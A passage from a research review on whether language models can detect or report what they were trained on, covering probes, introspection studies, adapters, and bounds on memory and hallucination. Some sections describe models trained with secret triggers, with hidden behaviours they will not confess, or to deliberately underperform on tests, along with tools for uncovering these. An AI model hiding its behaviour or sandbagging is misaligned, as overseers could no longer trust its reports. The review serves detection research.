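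*From Representation to Readout* tested whether probes can detect membership itself. On the dataset that Hallinan and colleagues built from old and new versions of Wikipedia articles, a probe on Qwen2-7B reached an AUC of 0.78 around layer 20, clearly beating a blind classifier based on word statistics. But the members were still older than the non-members, and a model's activity captures far more about a text than word statistics do, so the probe may have been detecting the text's age.

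Results were much weaker for Tulu 3, an open model with published post-training data. Comparing conversations from that data with held-out ones from the same two sources gave AUCs of 0.553 and 0.605 near the last layer. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on 32 randomly chosen olympiad problems and compared these with 32 others. The probe's AUC ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 across layers, much as it had before the fine-tuning, while the ordinary loss test reached 0.61. The probe therefore failed to detect problems known to be in the training data, though 64 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

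The researchers then measured how much the activity reveals about each next token, and separated the information that is present from the information that the model uses:

present = (baseline loss) − (loss of a probe that predicts the token from a layer's activity)

used = (baseline loss) − (loss when the model's own output step reads the same activity).

The baseline uses only how common each token is. Suppose it gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, the probe gives it 0.10 and the model's output step gives it 0.05. The information present is then 2.3 nats and the information used is 1.6, so 0.7 nats are in the model's activity but do not reach the output. Neither quantity shows membership by itself, so the researchers measured how much training changed each quantity for members and subtracted the change for non-members.

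Ordinary fine-tuning on the text of the problems increased both the information present and the information used more for members, and the difference grew with repeated passes. Active reconstruction, the method of Yin and colleagues, mainly reduced the information used. The reduction was smaller for members, which ended up to 0.20 nats per token ahead of non-members. The information present showed no comparable difference. This fits the idea that the method brings out traces already in the model. After fine-tuning, a stable direction separated members from non-members, but steering with it raised the AUC of a membership test only to 0.60. Steering with the entity directions, by contrast, could make a model refuse almost always.

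Training can also leave a trace that neither measure detects. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for correct final answers to mathematics problems without training it on the written solutions. The loss test on those solutions stayed at an AUC of 0.49, whereas two passes of ordinary training on them raised it to 0.91. The information present and used also changed by nearly the same amount for members and non-members. Yet the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the 64 problems it had practised and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on 64 held-out ones. The size of the final gap between the two sets is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points. Still, the practice seems to have changed what the model could do without making the solutions look more familiar.

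## Can a model report what it was trained on when asked?

A language model asked whether it trained on *Moby Dick* would almost certainly be right to answer "yes", but it could infer that from the book's fame, as could someone who had never used the model. Adding unpublished novels to the test would not help, because a model that answered "yes" for every famous title and "no" for every unknown one would score almost perfectly.

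A correct answer is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if someone else with the same information could not have given it.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a test. By its definition, a model knows a fact about itself through introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with access to the first model's training data does not. In practice, the researchers gave the second model many examples of the first model's behaviour instead of the first model's full training data.

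The questions were about how a model would respond to a prompt. For example, a model might have to give the second character of the response it would write if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, and tested both on new tasks. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

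In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction, yet its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

This ability was narrow. Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Even after fine-tuning, they could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked to predict. It may be able to do this for one word but not for a whole review.

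*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) points out that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so one may predict its own behaviour better than the other can simply because the two are so different. A stricter test compares a model with a near-copy, such as the same OLMo-2 model trained from a different random starting point.

Song and colleagues applied this test to probabilities, which most membership tests also use. For two sentences that differ slightly in grammar, they computed

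direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

and then asked the model in words which sentence was better English. If a model can report on its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-copy. Across 21 open models, the researchers found no such advantage. The correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25 on the grammar task, even within one model. They got the same negative result when they asked which of two words better continued a text, including nonsense texts with no correct answer.

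This matters for training data because the best-studied trace of training on a text is that the model assigns its words a higher probability. A model that can't report which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability is unlikely to base an answer about its training data on that trace. But the result doesn't rule out the ability, because Song and colleagues tested only open models and did not train them to report their probabilities.

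Newer models have not clearly done better at describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on nine evaluations of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They also asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them to predict the rates of "capable AI agents in general" instead gave 0.28. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35.

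The models seem to have described AI assistants in general, with a bias in their own favour. When the researchers gave models only a description and asked about harmful behaviour, the models gave rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for a generic AI agent. Answers about training data could also describe language models in general, since "I was trained on Wikipedia" is true of almost every large language model.

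### Questions about passages

Another way to question a model is to set it a task that should be easier if it has trained on a passage. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared four such tasks on six models released in 2023 and 2024. These tests need only the model's written answers:

- In the name cloze test, the researchers hide a name in the passage and the model has to supply it. The prompt asserts that the model has seen the passage in its training data.
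- In the multiple-choice test, the model has to pick the original passage from a set that also contains three paraphrases.
- In the completion test, the model continues the passage from its opening. It passes if at least 20 of the roughly 37 tokens in the true ending appear in its answer in the same order, not necessarily next to each other.
- In the familiarity ranking, which the researchers introduced, the model sees the original, a paraphrase and an unrelated passage, and ranks them by how likely they are to appear in a document with a given title. It passes if it puts them in exactly that order.

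The researchers treated a pass as a sign that the passage was in the training data (a member). They used about 100 passages from scientific papers from late 2020 as members and about 100 from papers from November 2024 to April 2025 as non-members. They also took passages from about 200 Wikipedia articles, using the December 2020 version as the member and the April 2025 version as the non-member.

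The table shows how often two of the models passed on the scientific papers.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old papers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new papers | GPT-4o, old papers | GPT-4o, new papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name cloze | 64% | 60% | 61% | 50% |
| Multiple choice | 92% | 82% | 74% | 69% |
| Completion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Familiarity ranking | 47% | 34% | 46% | 32% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was able to tell original passages from paraphrases 82% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, even though the passages came from papers written after its training data ended. It must have used something other than memory of the passages, possibly style, since another language model had written the paraphrases. The researchers attribute the high pass rates to reasoning and generalization, and warn that such tests become harder to interpret as models improve.

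For a test with only two outcomes,

AUC = (1 + share of members that pass − share of non-members that pass) / 2.

Claude scored 0.55 on the multiple-choice test. Across the four methods, the AUC ranged from 0.42 to 0.57. GPT-4o had the highest AUC, on the familiarity ranking, but with about 100 passages in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.07.

Models also appear to have treated the familiarity ranking as a question about subject matter. When Janicki and colleagues asked for scores from 0 to 10, models usually gave both the original and the paraphrase 8 to 10, and the unrelated passage 0 to 3. That is a sensible response, because the prompt is about what belongs in a document, not what the model has encountered.

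When the researchers hid every name in a passage, all six models recovered more names from the old papers than from the new ones. Claude recovered 46% from the old and 36% from the new. This hints that the models remembered the passages, but the gap could have another cause, since the new papers probably contain more names that became common only after the training data ended.

The study's main weakness is that it inferred membership from dates. A paper from 2020 may not have been in a model's training data, or the developer may have included only its abstract. If only half the supposed members were real, the measured difference in pass rates would be about half the true difference. Conversely, much of the wording in the new Wikipedia passages may come from older versions that the models trained on. The results show that these methods were unreliable under realistic conditions, but they can't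 show how well the methods would work with verified members.

### Questions about people and organizations

In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) report far better results on a different task, which is to determine whether a model's training data contained information about a person or organization. This uses the loosest reading of membership, where any mention of the entity counts, whatever the document or wording.

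Their method borrows from police interviews. The prompt gives a name and a list of related names and dates as clues, then asks who or what the entity is. The researchers repeat the question with variations, such as reordering the clues, leaving some out or replacing one with a false clue. They measure how similar the answers are in meaning, and a classifier trained on known members and non-members uses these similarities to decide whether the entity is a member. The researchers expect a model to keep returning to the same facts only if it has real information about the entity.

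On the open model OpenLLaMA-7B, whose training data is known, the AUC reached 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organizations. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best variant for people gave the model different subsets of the clues and caught 72.5% of members. Changing the order of the clues gave the highest AUC but caught only about 27% at that rate.

The method uses the information a model gives about an entity and doesn't involve asking whether the model encountered that entity in training, so a high AUC is not evidence that a model can report on its training data. Zhu and Yang also offer a theorem: if the training data contained nothing about an entity, no question can make the model produce information about it beyond what the prompt supplied. But they assume that the model never invents facts about unseen entities, and the theorem follows almost immediately from that assumption. Real models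 do invent such facts, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did about the unknown Michael Batkin. Zhu and Yang reply that invented facts should vary between prompts, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

A more serious concern is how the researchers built the two groups. Members were people and organizations with their own Wikipedia pages, and each member's clues came from that one page. For non-members, the researchers joined halves of two real names and took each clue from a different, randomly chosen page. Only the members' clues therefore fit together, so a model could answer consistently about a member even if the name never appeared in its training data.

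One of the models, Qwen2.5-72B, sometimes replied to questions about non-members that the clues looked like a random assortment of names and dates. The AUC also generally rose as the researchers supplied more clues. This fits their view that clues help the model recall what it memorized, but it would also happen if the classifier were detecting whether the clues were coherent. To separate these explanations, they could give the model coherent clues about an invented person and mismatched clues about a real one. The test also needs obscure real people, because people with Wikipedia pages are already somewhat famous.

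### Reports of fine-tuned behaviour

Models have sometimes described what they learned in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Betley and others fine-tuned models to write insecure code. Afterwards, the models could make statements such as "The code I write is insecure", although another model might also infer this. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training data may already have linked such code with descriptions of it as dangerous, so the model could have learned the description along with the behaviour.

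A model can also follow a rule without being able to state it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. When asked what it would cook with, the model left out all five for about 90% of dishes, up from 4% before fine-tuning. But when asked which ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, it named 0.16 of the five on average, down from 0.48. A version trained by rewarding the absence of these ingredients named 0.07.

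This is partly because the training had suppressed the words themselves. The share of answers naming at least one of the five ingredients for a professional chef's version of a dish fell from 93% to 36% after fine-tuning on recipes, and to 14% after training with rewards. Training a model not to reproduce a copyrighted book might similarly make it less likely to mention the book, regardless of how much the model had retained from it.

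Agarwal argues that the model still had access to its rule, because its answers about which ingredients it would use matched its recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based only on how often it avoided each ingredient. However, the model in that comparison left garlic out of only 19% of dishes, whereas a model that leaves out all five ingredients 90% of the time must leave out garlic at least that often. The 87.8% figure is therefore weak evidence about the models that had learned the rule.

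Researchers can also train models to give such reports. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, used an adapter, a small set of additional weights that they can attach to a model. They made many fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known answer to the question "What topic were you trained on?", and trained a single adapter to minimize

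average over versions i of [loss on the correct answer for version i, with the adapter attached].

The adapter has to work for every version, so it can't just memorize one answer. The researchers then attached it to versions it had not been trained on.

In one experiment, each fine-tuned version of a model brought up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model without the adapter.

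In a second experiment, the model came closer to reporting the content of its training documents. The researchers trained each version of the model on 100 invented news stories about a single event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver. They had generated the stories from a headline, which they left out of the training data. The model then had to state the headline. It scored 4.22 with a new adapter and 1.00, the minimum, without it. So a model can learn to summarize what it was trained on, at least when all its recent training concerned a single event.

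These adapters did not transfer between tasks. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to reveal the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 codes right on any of the five models they tested.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got adapters to work on a wider range of models. They used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied behaviours, and added a training stage that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. Given ten guesses per model, an AI investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. When the researchers questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the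 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once.

The adapter also produced many false reports, tending to make models claim behaviours from its training that they did not have. For instance, models that deliberately underperformed on tests admitted to something like it in 33% of answers, but comparable models that did not underperform made similar claims in 15.8%. An adapter trained to answer "Did you train on this text?" would need a much lower error rate to be useful when few of the texts were in the training data.

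It is also debatable whether such an answer is the model's own report, because the adapter changes the model and may work more like a probe that gives its results in words. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding a single fixed direction to a smaller model's activity more than doubled its rate of correct reports, which suggests the information was already in the model in an accessible form. They don't claim their method meets Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection.

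### Why habits are easier to report than documents

Fine-tuning a model on a habit uses hundreds or thousands of examples that all push it in the same direction. The habit then affects many of the model's answers, and can affect its answers about the habit too. A document that appeared once in training changes the model only slightly, and that change may not influence any answer unless the conversation involves the document.

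Describing a habit also requires less searching than naming a training document. Goel and colleagues compare the secret code to a password that a program stores only in scrambled form. Someone reading the program can see that it prints "yes" for the right password, but can't work out what the password is. A model may likewise respond differently to a document it was trained on without being able to name it. The comparison is imperfect, because models can recite some much-repeated texts in full.

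Showing the model the document would remove the need to search for a trace of it, since any trace could then affect the model's internal activity as it reads. But the model would still have to judge whether the text was more familiar than it would have been without training on it. A model can compare its habits with those of other assistants, which its training data describes, but it has no copy of itself that didn't train on the document. Auditors without a reference model have the same problem, and their best test in the OLMo-2 experiment did only slightly better than guessing. Perfect access to its own token probabilities would not by itself let a model do better than an auditor with the same probabilities.

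### Asking two models that differ only in the text

None of these studies asked the same question of two models that differed only in whether they had trained on the text. This comparison would be the most direct test of self-report. It would also solve a problem with applying Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection to training data. If the second model had all of the first model's data, it could find the text there, so knowing that the text was in the data would never count as introspection. The second model should instead have the same data except for the text in question.

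For each text x, the researchers would measure

report effect(x) = P("yes" from the model trained with x) − P("yes" from the model trained without x).

Suppose two models differ only in whether they trained on a particular text. The effect of that training is the difference in their probabilities of answering "yes" when asked whether they trained on it. If both probabilities are 97% for a famous novel, the effect is zero, even though one model's answer is correct. If the probabilities are 12% and 9% for an obscure blog post, the effect is 3 percentage points, so training on the post influenced the answer even though both models would usually answer "no". The comparison removes the influence of fame because both models have the same other information about the text.

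The Hubble pairs and the OLMo-2 twins would be suitable models, and the twins have already been through post-training. Researchers could control for any general tendency to say "yes" by randomly dividing a set of texts between two models' training data and asking both models about all of them. They could also compare the models' answers when given only a text's title with their answers when given the full text, since a model might recognize a text it can't recall from its title.

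The experiment would have to be large. If self-report only matched the plain loss test's AUC of 0.519 on documents inserted once, detecting the effect with 80% power at the 5% level would take roughly 3,600 members and as many non-members. Janicki and colleagues took 100 of each from scientific papers. Comparing both models' answers to the same text should reduce the number of texts needed, and repeated texts should have a larger effect.

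If the models' answers did not reveal what they were trained on, the researchers could train both models to answer correctly for half of the texts and test them on the other half. Because the texts were assigned at random, the models could not rely on a text's age, subject or fame, so success on the second half would have to come from a trace of the training. The researchers could then give a simple classifier the same model's token probabilities. If the classifier did as well, asking the model would be a more convenient way to read the trace, but it would provide no information that an outside test could not.

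## Are there theoretical limits on knowing what was absent?

Any model that learns to recognize what was absent from its training data has limited memory, learns mostly from examples of what was present, and sees only a sample of what exists. Mathematical results on each of these constraints apply to any learning system, but they rest on assumptions that real models only partly meet.

### The memory needed to recognize a list

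A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, is a way to check whether an item is on a list without keeping the list. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program uses a few fixed formulas (hash functions) to turn the item into positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, it computes the positions again and returns "yes" if all of those bits are 1.

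For example, a program might use a row of 16 bits, all initially 0, and two formulas that each match a statement to one bit. Storing "Ana was born on 4 May" might set bits 3 and 11 to 1, and storing "Ben was born on 9 June" might set bits 7 and 14. If the formulas match "Ana was born on 5 May" to bits 5 and 11, the program answers "no" because bit 5 is still 0. If they match "Cara was born on 1 March" to bits 7 and 11, the program answers "yes" because both bits are already set, although nobody stored that statement. The program can therefore be wrong only when it answers "yes".

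Any program that accepts every stored item and wrongly accepts a share ε of all other items needs at least

log₂(1/ε) bits per stored item,

provided that the other items vastly outnumber the stored ones. To see why, suppose the list has n items out of u possible ones. Identifying the list from scratch takes about n × log₂(u/n) bits, plus a small term that cancels out. Someone who has the filter needs to search only the εu items that it accepts, which takes about n × log₂(εu/n) bits. The filter must have supplied the difference, which is n × log₂(1/ε).

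The minimum is 6.6 bits per item for a false-positive rate of 1%, and 19.9 bits for a rate of one in a million. Bloom's design needs about 44% more. By comparison, an exact record of 10,000 random 13-digit numbers takes about 31 bits per number.

A filter that accepts 1% of plausible falsehoods can still accept more falsehoods than facts, because there are usually far more plausible falsehoods than facts. If there are a thousand falsehoods for every stored fact, the filter accepts ten falsehoods per fact, so only one in eleven of the statements it accepts is true.

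Birthdays illustrate this for a model that answers questions. With about 8.5 bits per person (log₂ 365), a program can give the right date for everyone on its list, but it will also give an arbitrary date for a stranger. Checking each date against a filter with a 1% false-positive rate barely helps, because at least one of the 365 dates will pass for 97% of strangers. To reject 99% of strangers, the program needs about 15 bits per person. The extra 6.6 bits are almost as much memory as the dates themselves require.

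### The rate-distortion theorem

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, extended this reasoning to language models. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces. Guo and Li consider facts that follow no pattern, such as phone numbers, and make the closed-world assumption, which is that any statement not on the list of facts counts as false. The model gives each statement a confidence x between 0 and 1. Let μ_K be the distribution of these scores over facts, and μ_N the distribution over non-facts. The memory required is then

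bits per fact = KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) × log₂[μ_K(x) / μ_N(x)],

where the sum runs over all levels of confidence, and μ_K and μ_N are the distributions that make the result as small as possible without exceeding the permitted errors. The formula becomes exact as the list grows and the facts become a vanishing share of all plausible statements. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. A model without any memory of the facts would give them the same scores as non-facts, so it needs memory to make the scores differ.

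The Bloom-filter bound is a special case. If every fact scores 1 and a share ε of non-facts also scores 1, the sum is log₂(1/ε). If the model may also forget one fact in ten, a 1% false-positive rate requires

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.99) = 5.84 − 0.33 = 5.5 bits.

Forgetting a tenth of the facts therefore saves only about one bit per fact. Forgetting also doesn't make it practical to eliminate false positives. If the model accepts any facts at all but no non-facts, the formula gives infinity, which means the memory needed per fact grows without limit as the number of plausible statements grows.

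Guo and Li show that a model with too little memory would waste some of it by expressing doubt about everything it is unsure of, if errors are penalized by their logarithmic loss. For a confidence of x, this loss is −ln x for a fact and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact. The best solution gives all facts the same confidence, x*. It gives most non-facts a confidence of 0 and the remaining share, q*, the same confidence as the facts. This requires log₂(1/q*) bits of memory per fact.

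The reason is that a score is useful only if it reflects what the memory can distinguish. If the stored information rules a statement out, the best score is 0. Otherwise, the statement looks just like a fact, and nothing stored justifies a lower score. No confidence threshold can remove such false statements without removing the facts too.

Under the theorem, the shared confidence can be high or low, depending on how training weighs the two kinds of error. With a 1% false-positive rate and equal weight on the average fact and the average non-fact, the best shared confidence is 99%. If training instead weighted a thousand non-facts for every fact, the best shared confidence would be 9%, the true share of facts among the accepted statements. A model's confidence could therefore accurately reflect how unreliable it is on such facts overall without distinguishing its false answers from its true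 ones.

Guo and Li tested the theory on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The models had about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters and were trained to distinguish a list of 15,145 random 15-letter strings from all other 15-letter strings. Each of the 30,000 training passes included every listed string and an equal number of new unlisted ones. The models gave many unlisted strings the same high confidence as the listed ones, though the scores spread out when training put little weight on the listed strings. The models used about 12% more information than the minimum for the errors they made.

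These models had very little memory for the task, storing about 2 bits per parameter. In one run, the errors corresponded to a minimum of 1.6 bits per fact. At that level, the theory predicts that a model will be as confident in a third of all non-facts as it is in the facts.

In a second experiment, Guo and Li used adapters to fine-tune Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs began with the first four digits of real ones and had a correct final check digit. Across twelve runs, the models used 14 to 22% more information than the minimum. The results for ISBNs and random numbers fell in the same range, so the model's earlier training did not noticeably reduce the memory required, though it did help the model learn faster. One of the ISBN runs stored about 3.4 bits per fact,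 and even a perfectly efficient model with that much memory would classify 9% of the false numbers as real.

### Learning from true statements only

In these experiments, the models also trained on non-facts labelled as false. Ordinary training text contains some corrections and denials, but it does not label each of the countless statements it lacks. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied what a learner can work out from positive examples alone.

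In Gold's setting, a language is any set of items. The learner has a list of candidate languages, and an adversary chooses one of them. The adversary presents that language's items one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but must eventually present every item. After each item, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right language, even if it cannot determine that it has done so.

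This can be impossible even with simple candidates. Suppose the candidates are all the finite sets of whole numbers, plus the set of all whole numbers. The adversary presents 1 repeatedly until the learner names {1}, which a successful learner must eventually do, since {1} may be the right answer. The adversary then presents 2 until the learner names {1, 2}, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the right answer is the set of all whole numbers, but the learner keeps naming finite sets and never settles on it. At any moment, the learner can't tell whether a missing number is outside the language or hasn't come up yet.

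In 1980, Dana Angluin determined exactly when identification is possible. Each candidate language L must contain a finite "tell-tale" set T such that

no candidate that contains T is a proper subset of L.

Once all of T has appeared, the learner can choose L without the risk that a smaller candidate is the right one. In the example, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale set, because any finite set T is itself a smaller candidate.

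*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to checking a model's output. It treats the true statements as an unknown language K and the statements a model can produce as a set G. The model never hallucinates if G lies entirely within K. A detector sees examples from K, can check whether any given statement is in G, and must eventually determine whether the model hallucinates. The paper proves that a detector can do this for a collection of candidate languages if and only if a learner can identify the right language in the collection in Gold's sense.

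One half of the proof is straightforward, because a learner that has identified K can search all possible statements for one that is in G but not in K. For the other half, the researchers use a detector to identify K. They discard every candidate that lacks an item already presented, which leaves K and the candidates that contain all of K and more. They then run the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually flags the candidates that are too large, and the first one left unflagged is K.

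If the examples include false statements labelled false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages. The detector flags the model as soon as a statement labelled false is found in G. But the proof assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, and it sets no limit on how long this takes. Until a false output appears, the detector cannot rule one out.

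The impossibility result also depends heavily on the candidate languages. Karbasi and colleagues illustrate it with languages that consist of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2 and so on, but a learner can easily identify these by guessing the smallest number presented so far, which is eventually correct. Structure in the candidates can therefore let a learner infer, from positive examples alone, what is absent.

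Random data can help too. Clark (2001), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, argues that nearly all linguistically interesting classes of languages become identifiable with probability one if the examples come from an ergodic random process, roughly one whose long-run frequencies settle to fixed values. Unlike an adversary, a random process can't reliably keep withholding an item. If each example has a one in a thousand chance of being a particular sentence, the chance that the sentence is missing from 10,000 independent examples is less than 1 in 20,000.

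Karbasi and colleagues state that their results extend to randomly generated data, which seems to contradict Clark. The results probably differ because they let the learner assume different things about probabilities. If a true statement can be arbitrarily rare, a learner can't rule it out however many examples lack it, but a learner that knows roughly how often true statements should occur can eventually treat a statement's absence as evidence that it is false.

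Gold's setting is demanding even with suitable assumptions, because a detector must establish whether a model ever produces a falsehood. One false statement among infinitely many counts the same as a million. People who use a model usually care more about how often it is wrong, which they can estimate by checking a random sample of its answers. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell when the share of false statements exceeds a given threshold.

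A model can also avoid falsehoods without identifying the language. Karbasi and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a generator can eventually produce only new, correct items. It may do this by leaving out much of the language, so a generator that makes no errors has not necessarily learned which statements are false. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study this trade-off between hallucination and breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that, for any hallucination rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, there is a collection of languages for which no generator can achieve a lower rate or a greater breadth, even if it gives up the other entirely.

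### Estimating how much is missing

A learner may be able to estimate how much it has missed without identifying which items it missed. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem during the Second World War as part of the effort to break the German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). Their method bases the estimate on the number of items that have appeared exactly once.

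Imagine a reader who has come across 100 statements of people's birthdays, chosen at random from a much larger collection:

| Times a person's birthday appeared | Number of people | Number of statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 36 | 100 |

The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next statement concerns a new person ≈ (statements about people seen once) / (all statements) = 20/100.

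This works because a statement picked at random from the 100 has a 20% chance of being the only one about the person it describes. Such a statement would have been new to someone who had read the other 99. The 100th statement therefore had about a 20% chance of being new, and the 101st should have about the same chance.

This estimate, known as the missing mass, contains no information about who is missing. It doesn't give the number of missing people either, since the 20% could consist of a few fairly well-known people or millions of obscure ones.

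It also requires independent examples, but much of the web consists of copies. If another website had copied all 100 statements, no birthday would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would drop from 20% to zero even though the reader had learned nothing new. A developer would have to remove the copies before counting. The estimate also applies only to further statements from the same source, so it would be too low for users who ask mainly about obscure people.

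### Why facts seen once predict hallucinations

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connects the missing mass to false statements. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match frequencies, so it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. If a fifth of true statements are missing from the training data, a calibrated model should give roughly a fifth of its probability to statements it has not seen. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

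Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In their version, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and unrelated to the answers to other questions. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Each question has at least m wrong answers, where m is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model assigns a probability above 1/m to the answers in the training data and how often it does so to its own answers.

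With s = 20% and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 18% after 100 million examples. After a million examples the bound is about 8%, and for the 100 statements in the table it doesn't rule out any error rate. The researchers also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above s when N is large, so the bound can't be improved much.

The bound would apply even to a model that remembered every fact it had seen, because the facts seen once serve only to estimate how many were never seen. Forgetting would cause additional errors.

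Training on ordinary text tends to make δ small. If δ were large, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would lower its loss, and training tends to make such changes. However, a model can still avoid errors, within the bound, by giving up calibration. If it answers every new question with "I don't know", δ rises by about the missing mass and the bound falls to around zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, before assistant training. A simple program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid them by saying "I don't know" whenever it can't look up or calculate the answer.

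In practice, models often guess. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in 2025, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They blame this partly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". A model also can't abstain on new questions unless it can recognize that they are new, and Guo and Li's theorem shows how much memory that takes.

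More training data would reduce the missing mass, but might not be enough to remove the errors. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows this using a model's innovation rate, the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, all the training statements are true, so a model with no innovation can't hallucinate, while a model with some innovation hallucinates with high probability. One of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds became weaker as the training data grew, which left open whether enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't weaken in this way, and it doesn't need the extra assumption that Kalai and Vempala had used to avoid the weakening.

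### Structure, spare capacity and an external index

Das and Srivastava's result assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for much of what people ask. A model can calculate a sum it has never seen, and one that has learned where a city is can reject many false statements about its climate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes one-off details, for which errors are unavoidable in this setting, from recurring regularities such as grammar, for which errors are avoidable.

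Structure can also help when a model can't infer the fact itself. The last digit of an ISBN follows from the other twelve, so a simple calculation rejects nine out of ten random strings of 13 digits. No such rule shows which of the remaining numbers belong to real books. Guo and Li's false ISBNs all passed this check, so their test measured only the part of the task that requires memory.

It is less clear whether large models run out of memory. At 2 bits per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 could store 64 billion bits, or 20 bits for each of its 3.2 billion training documents. That would be just enough to recognize every document with a false-positive rate of one in a million, if the model stored nothing else. A false-positive rate of 1% would take about a third of the capacity. The memory limit doesn't rule out a model that recognizes most of its training documents, but such a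 model would have much less room for language and knowledge.

Ordinary training does not seem to use capacity this way. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from models that went through the same facts 30,000 times rather than about once. Guo and Li also argue that patterns and isolated facts compete for memory:

information about isolated facts ≤ (all information stored) − (information about patterns).

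Patterns reduce the loss on many texts at once, so training tends to favour them over rare facts. As evidence, Guo and Li cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and others with 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store more than 1,000 bits per profile, so it probably had enough total capacity. The number of exposures seems to have mattered more, which suggests that a larger model would not necessarily be better at recognizing rare facts.

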